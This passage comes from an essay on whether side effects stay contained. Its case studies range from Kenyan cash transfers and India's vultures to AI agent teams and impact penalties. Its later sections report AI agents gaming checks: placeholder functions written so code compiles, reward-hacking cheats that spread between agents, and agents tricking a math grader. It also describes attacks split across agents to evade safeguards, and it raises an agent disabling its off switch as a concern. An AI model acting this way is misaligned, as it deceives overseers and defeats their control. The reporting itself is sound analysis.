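The three studies covered different countries and kinds of input, so time is probably not the only reason their results differ. But it makes sense that firms eventually find replacements. In an earlier version of the Japanese study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading relationships. A year after the earthquake, Japan's industrial production was growing as fast as it had before.

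In a supply chain, the parts depend on each other most in the first months after a disruption, before firms find new suppliers. In Simon's building, by contrast, the rooms hardly affect each other for the first hour but do after a week. A planner who wants to know whether a side effect will stay contained therefore has to know whether the effects between parts grow or fade over time. Firms can protect themselves in the early months by keeping spare parts or a second supplier, but they have to pay for these even in years without an earthquake.

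### Money for some villages but not others

Effects that spread widely can also be good. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied what happened when the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity.

The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money. They first randomly labelled clusters of neighbouring villages "high" or "low", then randomly selected two-thirds of the villages in each high cluster and one-third in each low cluster. In the selected villages, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, received the money. The villages that received nothing therefore varied in how many of their neighbours were paid. In the peak year for payments, the money amounted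 to about 16% of annual output in the selected villages.

About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients were spending $339 a year more than they otherwise would have, an increase of about 13%. Households that had received nothing were spending $335 more, also about 13%. (These amounts are adjusted for lower prices in Kenya, and on the same scale each household's transfer was worth $1,871.) The researchers found no sign that the households without transfers had run down their savings or received significant gifts from neighbours. Their extra income came mostly from wages.

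Firms' revenue rose by 65% in the villages that received money and by 48% in those that didn't. A simple comparison of the two groups missed these gains because firms in both had benefited. It showed revenue about $30 per household lower in the villages that received money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who measures side effects by comparison with a nearby place that looks unaffected could miss them in the same way.

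Yet prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even in the months with the largest payments. Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner who spends much of the day waiting can grind more grain without buying another mill.

Spare capacity may also explain much of the contrast with the earthquake. The American car plants couldn't get enough Japanese parts, so their output quickly fell. The Kenyan mills had idle hours, so extra demand mainly increased output and did little to raise prices for other customers. Spare burners in home kitchens and the margins in Westland's helicopters similarly determined whether one job interfered with another.

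Cash transfers can hurt people who don't receive them when the economy has less slack. Egger and colleagues cite research on cash transfers in the Philippines that found price rises of 5% to 7% for protein-rich foods, so a family that bought eggs but got no money would have been worse off.

The Kenyan gains also depended on the economy falling short of the efficient state that the first welfare theorem describes. If every mill and worker had already been fully busy, people could have produced more only by giving up leisure or other work. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months, with a standard error of about $1.40, so the true figure could be much smaller.

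Most of the measured effects came from payments within two kilometres, and spending was still higher two years after the payments began. But the study could not detect an effect that reached every village equally. Up to a fifth of local spending may have gone to goods from outside the area, and the researchers did not track that money.

The Kenyan results show a problem with measuring impact by size alone. Households that received no cash made up about two-thirds of the population and accounted for 82% of the increase in household spending. A measure that counted how many people an action affected, and by how much, would treat a 13% rise in a family's spending like a 13% fall, so it would penalise the programme mainly for making recipients' neighbours better off.

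To judge whether the effects were harmless, Egger and colleagues separated changes in incomes and prices from effects that reach people directly, as smoke does. They looked for direct effects by asking households about health, crime, education, psychological well-being and other matters, and found no significant harm to those that had received nothing. Inequality of wealth rose slightly in the villages without payments, which might bother people who compare themselves with their neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other direct effects.

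## A cattle drug and India's vultures: side effects no planner was looking for

The surveys in Kenya could detect direct harm to neighbours only if someone thought to ask about it. Nobody thought to check whether a common human painkiller would harm vultures when Indian farmers began giving it to cattle in the 1990s.

The painkiller was diclofenac, which doctors had prescribed since the 1970s. Its patent expired in the early 1990s, and Indian companies began selling cheap versions. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) dates its wide use on livestock from 1994. India may have had more than 50 million vultures at the time. Within a few years over 95% of them had died, the fastest decline of any bird species on record.

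### From the injection to the water supply

Finding the cause took ten years. *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) reports that 85% of 259 dead vultures examined had deposits typical of kidney failure. Tests on the freshest bodies ruled out heavy metals, pesticides and several viruses. Because the birds lived mainly on dead livestock, the researchers asked 74 vets and drug sellers which livestock drugs could damage kidneys and would still be active when eaten. Diclofenac was the only drug that met both conditions.

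The researchers then found diclofenac in all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 others. When they fed 20 captive vultures meat from treated animals, 13 died of kidney failure, while all six birds fed meat from untreated animals survived. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) reported the same residues and kidney damage in dead birds from India and Nepal.

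Most carcasses were harmless, since cattle break the drug down within days and endanger vultures only if they die soon after treatment. But *The Vulture Emergency* (2026), a fact sheet from the Convention on Migratory Species (CMS) and the World Organisation for Animal Health, cites models in which vultures decline rapidly even when fewer than one carcass in 200 is lethal. If one in 200 is lethal and a vulture eats every three days, or about 120 times a year, its chance of avoiding the lethal carcasses all year is roughly 0.995<sup>120</sup>, or 55%. Vultures don't breed until they are five and lay only one or two eggs a year, so they can't replace losses that large.

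A flock of vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, while dogs and rats leave flesh behind and spread disease. As the vultures disappeared, carcasses rotted in dumps on the edges of towns, and people threw some into rivers. National sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. Frank and Sudarshan also estimate that faecal bacteria in water more than doubled in the urban parts of districts that had suited vultures, though the monitoring stations reported unevenly.

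### Counting the human deaths

Nobody had counted the vultures in each district before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of where the three affected species could live. They compared how death rates changed after 1994 in districts that overlapped heavily with those ranges and in districts that overlapped little. If yearly deaths rose by 0.7 per 1,000 people in the first group and by 0.2 in the second, for example, they would attribute the difference of 0.5 to the loss of vultures. This assumes that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, as they roughly did from 1988 to 1993.

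In their preferred estimate, which uses 153 districts, the loss of vultures added 0.48 deaths per 1,000 people a year between 2000 and 2005, an increase of 4.7%. They put the total at 104,386 deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. They value each life at $665,000, using a standard method based on what people will pay to reduce small risks, which brings the annual loss to $69.4 billion.

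The estimated effect depends heavily on how the researchers adjust for other changes. Without a separate trend for each state, the estimate is 1.26 deaths per 1,000. With state trends, it is 0.48, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.8. In a wider sample of more than 300 districts, similar adjustments reduce it to between 0.16 and 0.26, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate for urban areas is more stable, at about 0.6 in both samples.

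The official registers also missed about half of all deaths. The first systematic count of stray dogs, in 2012, found more dogs in the districts that had suited vultures, but those districts may always have had more. The published total is about half of what 0.48 per 1,000 would give for 430 million people, so it presumably comes from applying the rate to only some of them. But the comparison districts lost some vultures too, which would make the estimate too low. The case that people died because the vultures disappeared is fairly strong, especially in towns, but the figure of 100,000 a year is much less certain.

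### Bans and substitutes

India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but farmers could still get doses meant for people. Other drugs toxic to vultures partly replaced diclofenac, including aceclofenac, which turns into diclofenac inside the cow. According to CMS, India banned aceclofenac and ketoprofen for animals in 2023 and nimesulide in 2024. Two alternatives, meloxicam and tolfenamic acid, are safe for vultures. Meloxicam costs about the same as diclofenac but takes roughly four hours to work in cattle instead of 15 minutes. Open's *The Day of the Vulture* quotes a conservationist who adds that meloxicam doesn't reduce fever as some other drugs do, and that some early Indian versions were less effective.

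In Nepal, conservationists and officials persuaded vets, pharmacists and livestock keepers to give up the drug, and by 2012 it was no longer available. With the drug gone, vulture numbers have since grown by 13% a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *How Nepal's vultures made remarkable recovery* (2026), whereas most other populations in the region have stopped falling but have not recovered.

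Herald Goa's *Vultures disappear from 72% of nesting sites* (2026) reported in September that vultures in India have abandoned nearly 72% of their recorded nesting sites. Numbers have grown in some places. The Free Press Journal's *Beyond Tigers, Bandhavgarh’s Vulture Population Rises To 388* (2026) reports that the count in one tiger reserve rose from 172 in 2021 to 388 in May 2026, though these figures cover seven species. Breeding programmes are also releasing captive birds, but Choudhary (2026), in *India’s vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes*, warns that electrocution is a growing danger to them.

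### Why the injection looked contained

Everything a farmer had reason to watch went well. The drug was cheap, eased the cow's pain quickly, and harmed neither cattle nor people. If the cow lived, the residue was gone within days. The harm to vultures depended on how much of the drug remained in a carcass, which nobody measured because people didn't plan to eat the carcass.

Farmers needed the vultures, which removed their dead animals for free, so by tailcalled's argument from search they should have avoided harming the birds. They didn't, because nobody knew the injections harmed vultures. Even if farmers had known, they might not have stopped, because one farmer's injections made almost no difference to the number of vultures and the harm was an externality that fell mostly on other people.

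Vultures cleaned up after livestock farming, much as people clean up in Agre and Horswill's kitchens. Nobody paid for or directed this work, so it appeared in no one's budget. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that running enough machines to dispose of India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year. Farmers would also have to bring the carcasses to the machines, and one such machine in Delhi went unused for years.

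Almost anyone who keeps cattle, for any purpose, could accept the rule "Don't poison the scavengers." But as with torcetrapib, nobody could apply the rule to diclofenac before learning what the drug did. CMS now wants drug companies to test new veterinary painkillers on scavenging birds before regulators license them. Such tests should prevent a repeat of the diclofenac poisonings, but they will detect only harm that happens in the same way.

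### Do most interventions go this badly?

People write about the vultures because the result was terrible, while harmless farm products get little attention. A fair estimate of how often side effects spread would need a large set of similar interventions, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Removing invasive mammals from islands comes closer to this. Conservationists have eradicated rats, cats, goats and other introduced animals from hundreds of islands to protect native species. Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, found that 596 populations of 236 native animal species on 181 islands had benefited. Eight populations of seven species suffered, about 1.3% of the populations with a recorded effect. No species moved into a higher category of extinction risk.

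The true share could be higher. By 2025, conservationists had completed more than 1,500 eradications on over 960 islands, according to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, but they rarely monitored anything beyond whether the pest was gone. Jones and colleagues expect poor monitoring to hide benefits, and it could hide harm just as easily. Eradication planners are also trying to help native wildlife, so they have a reason to look for harm to it that the vets who prescribed diclofenac did not have.

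Removing rats helps seabirds because the effects of removing one species reach another. The island record therefore supports the claim that these effects are usually good, as they were in the Kenyan villages, but it is poor evidence that they stay contained.

Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, is the best-known apparent failure. Conservationists finished removing its cats in 2000. Rabbits then multiplied and stripped the vegetation, and innovations-report's *While the cat's away* quotes an estimate that nearly 40% of the island's area had changed by 2007. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) blamed the removal of the cats.

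Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009) replied in *Cats, Rabbits, Myxoma Virus and Vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the evidence didn't show that cats had been controlling the rabbits. Managers had also cut back releases of myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits. The plants had been recovering for 20 years, which gave the rabbits plenty to eat, and the climate had varied. Rabbit numbers had been that high before, and by 2009 they seemed to be falling again without cats or fresh virus. Seabirds had benefited quickly from the cats' removal.

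Given the reply, the cats' removal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the reply still lists it as one possible factor. A base rate is therefore hard to calculate even where the damage is obvious, because someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to the intervention. The count by Jones and colleagues covers only animals, so it would include stripped hillsides only if an animal population declined as a result.

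### Merton's reasons for surprise

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton sorted the reasons people fail to foresee what their actions will do. The most obvious is ignorance. Merton pointed out that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, so people often have to act without it. The farmers of 1994 fit this description, but drug makers fit it less well, because researchers had reported that related painkillers damaged birds' kidneys, though no one had published anything on diclofenac in birds.

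Merton's second reason is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. People had used diclofenac safely for two decades, which encouraged the belief that it was a safe drug. But the new use put it into animals whose carcasses were left in the open, where birds ate them.

Merton called the third reason the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider an action's other effects. Some of the drug's later use fits this description. The danger was public knowledge after 2004, but a farmer with a suffering cow could still prefer the faster injection.

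Values can have a similar effect when people regard an action as right in itself and don't ask what will follow. Many Hindus consider it wrong to kill a cow, so old cattle often die naturally and nobody eats them. This custom did no harm while there were vultures to eat the carcasses, but it became more dangerous once the vultures were gone.

Merton's last reason is that a public prediction can change what people do, so that it doesn't come true. In 2004 Oaks warned that the three species would be extinct within two to five years if the decline continued, according to AVMA's *Veterinary drug kills vultures abroad*. The warning helped bring about the bans, and all three species survive.

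A planner with more knowledge would make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds. It could predict the poisoning from the drug's chemistry and the birds' habits. But knowledge doesn't help a planner that has no reason to look beyond the immediate result, and a planner built to finish one task quickly may have no such reason.

### Rare disasters and the average

When recorded harm is rare, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a familiar intervention's side effects will stay contained, particularly if somebody is watching and can reverse the damage. But a low rate of recorded harm can't rule out rare disasters. If a careful survey of 181 islands found no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as one in 60, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of finding none.

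Whether that matters depends on how bad a disaster can be. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 farm products, of which 999 harm nobody and one does what Frank and Sudarshan think diclofenac did. The prediction that a product's effects will stay contained would be right 99.9% of the time, but the average would still be about 104 deaths per product per year. If losing the vultures had only a third of the estimated effect, the average would be about 35. On the original estimate, spending up to $69 million to test each product would pay for itself within a year, provided the tests reliably caught the bad one.

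Rejecting every intervention that might have hidden side effects would also do harm, because it would have left rats and cats on islands where removing them saved native birds. Diclofenac was so destructive because farmers across a whole subcontinent used it at once, the cause of the vultures' decline took a decade to find, and the birds breed too slowly to recover soon. These features suggest which interventions to check most carefully for side effects. A trial in one district, with someone counting the wildlife, would have put far fewer vultures at risk.

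## Dividing a job among people and AI agents

The division of work between farmers and vultures was unplanned, but managers divide jobs on purpose. Each worker then sees only part of the job, so the result is a fairly direct test of whether the job can be split. Some AI researchers ran tests like this on people because they hoped to build a safe AI system out of many small tasks.

### Programmers with a few minutes each

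The hope came from HCH, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. A person gets a question and a short time to answer it, but can pass smaller questions to assistants, who can do the same with assistants of their own. AI systems that imitate people would fill all these roles. Each would do only what a person might do in a short time, which seems safer than training one system to solve the whole problem by any means it can find. This works only if nearly every hard problem splits into pieces that someone can handle without knowing the rest.

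The research organisation Ought tried dividing programming puzzles among several people. Each programmer worked on a puzzle for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it to the next. A participant told John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the restaurant argument, that people spent their turns catching up on the notes and kept repeating each other's work. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

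In 2022 Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted this. Some work divides well, as on production lines and in competitive markets, but somebody has to find a good division, and for most problems people don't know how. He expected a business owner and a lawyer to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also a lawyer, even though the owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows contract law. HCH would also have to divide every subproblem it met, so one that nobody could divide might spoil the answer.

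An engineer who joined the discussion described teams of ten who constantly explained things to each other, until everyone understood much of the others' work. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and only a person who understood both would think of it. The engineer was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

One defender of HCH had predicted that the relay would go badly because it is hard to explain anything in ten minutes, and would have been more hopeful about half-hour turns. This objection is fair, since the experiment tested only very small pieces. The same defender argued that copies of one AI system could all use an elaborate way of cooperating once they had worked it out, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this but thought researchers should test such methods on people first.

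Another participant blamed conflicting motives. In economists' models, organisations are inefficient largely because their members want different things, whereas copies of one helpful person would all want the same thing. Someone replied with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, until they replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Each person worked out what they owed and paid it to the house. This saved most of the negotiation. The housemates had trusted each other all along, but they had lacked an easy way to tell how much risk one person's outing posed to the others. So even people with shared goals need an interface like this charge, which someone in the house had to invent.

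### One agent or several

Experiments on AI agents can vary the division of work while keeping the workers the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, and the researchers repeated the comparison with up to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the average success rates for a single agent and two of the teams:

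| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at the company's operations. None needed the others' results until the coordinator combined them. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and craft the wall. A team of agents had one look up the recipe, another check the available materials and a third craft the wall, although all of them could already see the materials. Their messages used up part of the budget they needed for the task.

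The researchers rated these two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, so they attribute the difference to how much each step depends on the one before. On average across all six sets, teams did about as well as single agents. Small differences in the rows for software and command-line work mean little, because each arrangement attempted only 20 of those tasks.

Kim and colleagues also found that, with a fixed computing budget, extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models pass that mark on many tasks, but somebody with plenty of money and little time may still want a team.

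*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests work that overlaps. In each of its 652 tasks, two coding agents add different features to the same program. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other, then software merges the two copies and tests both features. The features usually require changes in the same places, but they are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing code that contains all of them. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features alone. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

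Neither agent had anything to gain from the other's failure, so the results are evidence that conflicting interests don't cause most of the trouble. The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because the two were working on separate copies.

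The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. The messages reduced clashing edits but did not measurably raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use.

Since the researchers selected tasks that overlap, their results can't show how often ordinary work splits or set a general limit on team size. A sensible manager would probably give both features to one worker. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a November study of agents that build web applications, found that each agent had the least text to process when there were about eight agents. With more agents, the average per agent rose, and the total kept rising. The study measured the amount of processing and not the quality of the applications, but it suggests that well-organised teams can grow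 well past two before coordination takes up the largest share of that processing.

### A compiler that needed another compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes a job that was easy to divide at first but later could not be divided. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

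The team had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder, did the work and merged it with the other agents' work. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. This worked until the compiler passed 99% of the tests. Each agent then moved on to compiling a different small program.

Next, the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel and got stuck, because compiling it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

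Carlini used GCC, a compiler known to work, to divide the job again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC.

Suppose the kernel had a thousand files and the new compiler mistranslated five. A kernel built entirely with the new compiler would always fail, and every agent would work on the same bug. If each agent used the new compiler for only 50 random files, about 77% of the kernels would work, and nine in ten of the broken ones would contain only one mistranslated file. The agents would then mostly fix different bugs.

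Some files still compiled correctly one at a time but failed in pairs, much like Westland's troop seat and sensor. Finding those pairs required another method.

The agents' work on separate files had been mostly independent from the start, but this didn't help until each agent could see the result of its own changes. That required a finished compiler to already exist. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler designer, who called the agents' compiler "a competent textbook implementation". Programmers have divided compilers into similar parts for decades, so the project is better evidence that agents can use a known division than that they can find a new one. Even with a known division, new features frequently broke old ones towards the end of the project.

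### Half a million lines in eleven days

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports on a larger job. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its 535,496 lines were in a language called Zig. Sumner wanted them in Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. With up to 64 agents at once, the port took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model that the agents used.)

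Much of what made this possible existed before the agents began. The old program specified what each of its 1,448 files had to do. Its tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version, and they made more than a million individual checks on most systems. Sumner also spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code, and saved the result as a guide. This guide, which the pairs in *CooperBench* didn't have, let agents working on different files make matching choices without talking to each other.

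The agents still interfered with each other. About two minutes into the full run, one agent used a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a shared folder. Another agent restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards such changes. Sumner banned these commands and split the agents among four copies of the code. The copies shared a disk, however, so one slow search could hold up all reading and writing for minutes. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes of data or start about 10,000 processes, so Sumner set hard limits on memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

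Sumner also wanted to split the program into about 100 packages, which the Zig version had never had. Many parts depended on each other in circles, so one group of agents decided where the tangled code should go and another moved it. That exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents grouped by package and used as a list of small jobs.

When the subgoal was to get every package to compile, agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, so the packages compiled but those functions no longer did anything. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others only looked for faults in it, so much of the total cost of about $165,000 was spent on checking.

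The finished port introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of the Zig version added a file to a list inside a check that the addition had worked. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the file was never added. This caused an error in some web projects when a developer edited a file. The agents that compared the two versions line by line had missed the fault, and it didn't appear in test builds because those keep the checks.

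Translation is unusually easy to divide because the finished original settles most questions about how the parts should fit together. When Sumner spent a year writing the first version of Bun, he had no complete version to consult. The two projects therefore support a narrower claim than HCH needed: agents can divide a very large job if earlier work has already fixed how the parts connect and each agent can test its own part.

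### Cheating that crosses from one task to another

Even when tasks are separate, the workers may influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code, or write code to fool the test, which the instructions forbade.

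Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When that record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the following round to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents planted alongside the cheat stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Cheating also spread less in networks where an agent's neighbours were linked to each other than in networks with random links. Simon's account of weakly linked groups would suggest this, but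 the experiment was too small to settle the question.

The cheating partly carried over to new problems. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect stayed within one agent's conversation. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

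The effect also depends on the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Many of the other experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the exact rates may not apply to other teams. But agents can also start cheating on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

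A proof of one problem doesn't interfere with a proof of another. The library and the grader connected the proofs, and the library was meant to let agents build on each other's work.

A group can also do harm through tasks that each look acceptable on their own. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes hackers who split an attack among several agents to get past safeguards, which presumably judged each piece without seeing the others. Anderson concludes more broadly that properties that make single agents safe often fail to carry over to groups. This is a serious difficulty for goal-independent limits, because every agent in a group might keep to a sensible limit on its own subtask while the whole plan does damage.

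### When a machine takes over one task

The same question about separate parts arises when a machine takes over part of a paid job. People who estimate how much of a job will disappear by counting the tasks AI can do are assuming that the tasks are separate. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb assume instead that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the whole product. They build on Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

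Suppose a consultant has eight hours to write a report that involves four tasks. Each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality, and the value of the report is the four qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Now a machine takes over one task but does it only half as well, at quality 1. If the consultant goes home two hours early, the value falls to 8. If the consultant spends those hours on the other three tasks, it rises to about 19:

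1 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67 ≈ 19

Handing over a second task at the same quality would bring the value back down to 16. So an employer can't decide whether to automate a task just by comparing the machine with the worker on that task. In this model, automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay, because the remaining tasks contribute to a more valuable product.

Mert Demirer and colleagues model a job as a sequence of steps. Each time AI finishes a run of steps, a person has to check the work. Suppose a job has six steps that take a person ten minutes each, AI can do three of them, and checking a run takes 12 minutes however long the run is. If the three AI steps are next to each other, the person spends 30 minutes on the other steps and 12 on checking, or 42 in total. If they alternate with manual steps, there are three runs to check and the total is 66 minutes, which is longer than the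 60 minutes the whole job takes by hand.

It can therefore make sense to let AI do a step that a person does better, if the step falls in the middle of a run of AI steps. Longer runs also require more reliable models. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes three steps without error 73% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time does so 97% of the time. A modest improvement in a model could suddenly make it worthwhile to hand over much more of a job.

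Sumner's port is consistent with this. The agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code in long runs without returning each file to a person. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions for the whole run instead of fixing the code by hand. This way of working was possible because the steps agents could do came one after another. In many jobs they don't, and an employer would have to rearrange the work first, which takes effort and may suit one product better than another.

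### Procedures that serve many jobs

Developers often save the instructions for a recurring task in a file, usually called a skill, that agents can load as needed. If subtasks are largely independent of the overall goal, a modest collection of skills should cover a wide range of jobs.

The two programming projects suggest that supporting parts are the easiest to reuse, as they were in Whitney's machines. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, most of them built on the same procedure, in which one agent does the work, others look for faults and another applies the corrections. He used it to translate files, fix compiler errors and get tests to pass, and nothing in it is specific to Bun. In Carlini's team, some agents only wrote documentation or merged duplicate code, which almost any large program needs. The guide for translating Zig into Rust was far more specialised. It applied to more than a thousand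 files but would be useless to somebody writing a compiler.

Sumner's ban on discarding unsaved changes is a good example of a limit that applies whatever the goal. Any group of agents that shares a folder should follow it. Sumner had to learn it from a failure. Like the chip designers' rule about the distance between wires, it concerns a resource that several tasks share, and someone has to know that the tasks share it before they can write either rule.

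Reuse also makes tasks less separate. If a hundred agents load the same file of instructions, one mistake in it can affect all hundred tasks, even if they have nothing else in common. DeepMind's agents passed on a trick for fooling the grader through the same library that held their useful methods. A team could keep such a mistake from spreading by giving each agent its own instructions, but then each agent would have to work out the useful methods for itself.

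## Penalties on side effects: would contained plans give a measure of impact?

Sumner protected the Bun port by banning particular commands after agents had caused trouble with them. Researchers who design impact measures want a penalty that works without such a list. They have mostly developed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

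total = task reward − β × d(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state of the world and *s*′ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and the weight β sets how much task reward the agent should give up to keep that difference small.

### A lamp on the landing

Suppose a robot has to carry a box out of a flat. Its model covers only a lamp and a door on the landing. The lamp is either intact or broken and the door is either open or closed, which makes four possible states. At first the lamp is intact and the door is closed. The robot can open the door, close it or break the lamp in one step each, but it can't mend the lamp. The shortest route would knock the lamp over.

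Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state:

d(*s*, *s*′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(*s*′, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*), 0)

The sum covers all N states *x*. If nothing happens by chance, R(*s*, *x*) is γ<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of steps from *s* to *x*, and it is zero if the agent can never get there. With γ = 0.9 and the starting state as the baseline, the values are as follows:

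| State to reach | From the baseline | With the door left open | With the lamp broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp intact, door closed | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lamp intact, door open | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp broken, door closed | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Lamp broken, door open | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average loss | | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

Breaking the lamp therefore counts ten times as much as leaving the door open. If the robot loses 0.2 points by going round the lamp, it will take the detour when β is 1 but not when β is 0.1.

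Earlier methods penalized an agent based only on whether it could return to where it started. The agent got the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so if it had to break eggs to make an omelette, it had no further reason to be careful.

In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a set of auxiliary goals takes the place of the reachable states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* as

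penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − Q<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, nothing)|

Q<sub>*i*</sub> is the total reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The goals can be random. The designer divides the penalty by a scale, such as the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, and multiplies it by a weight. Suppose that breaking the lamp lowers the robot's Q value for lighting the landing from 10 to 0, leaves the one for keeping the door shut at 10, and raises the one for collecting broken glass from 7 to 9. The penalty is 10 + 0 + 2 = 12, or 0.44 after dividing by 27, the sum of the Q values for doing nothing.

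Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that people are about to switch off can improve its prospects for nearly every goal by disabling the switch. A penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains can also discourage changes that people want.

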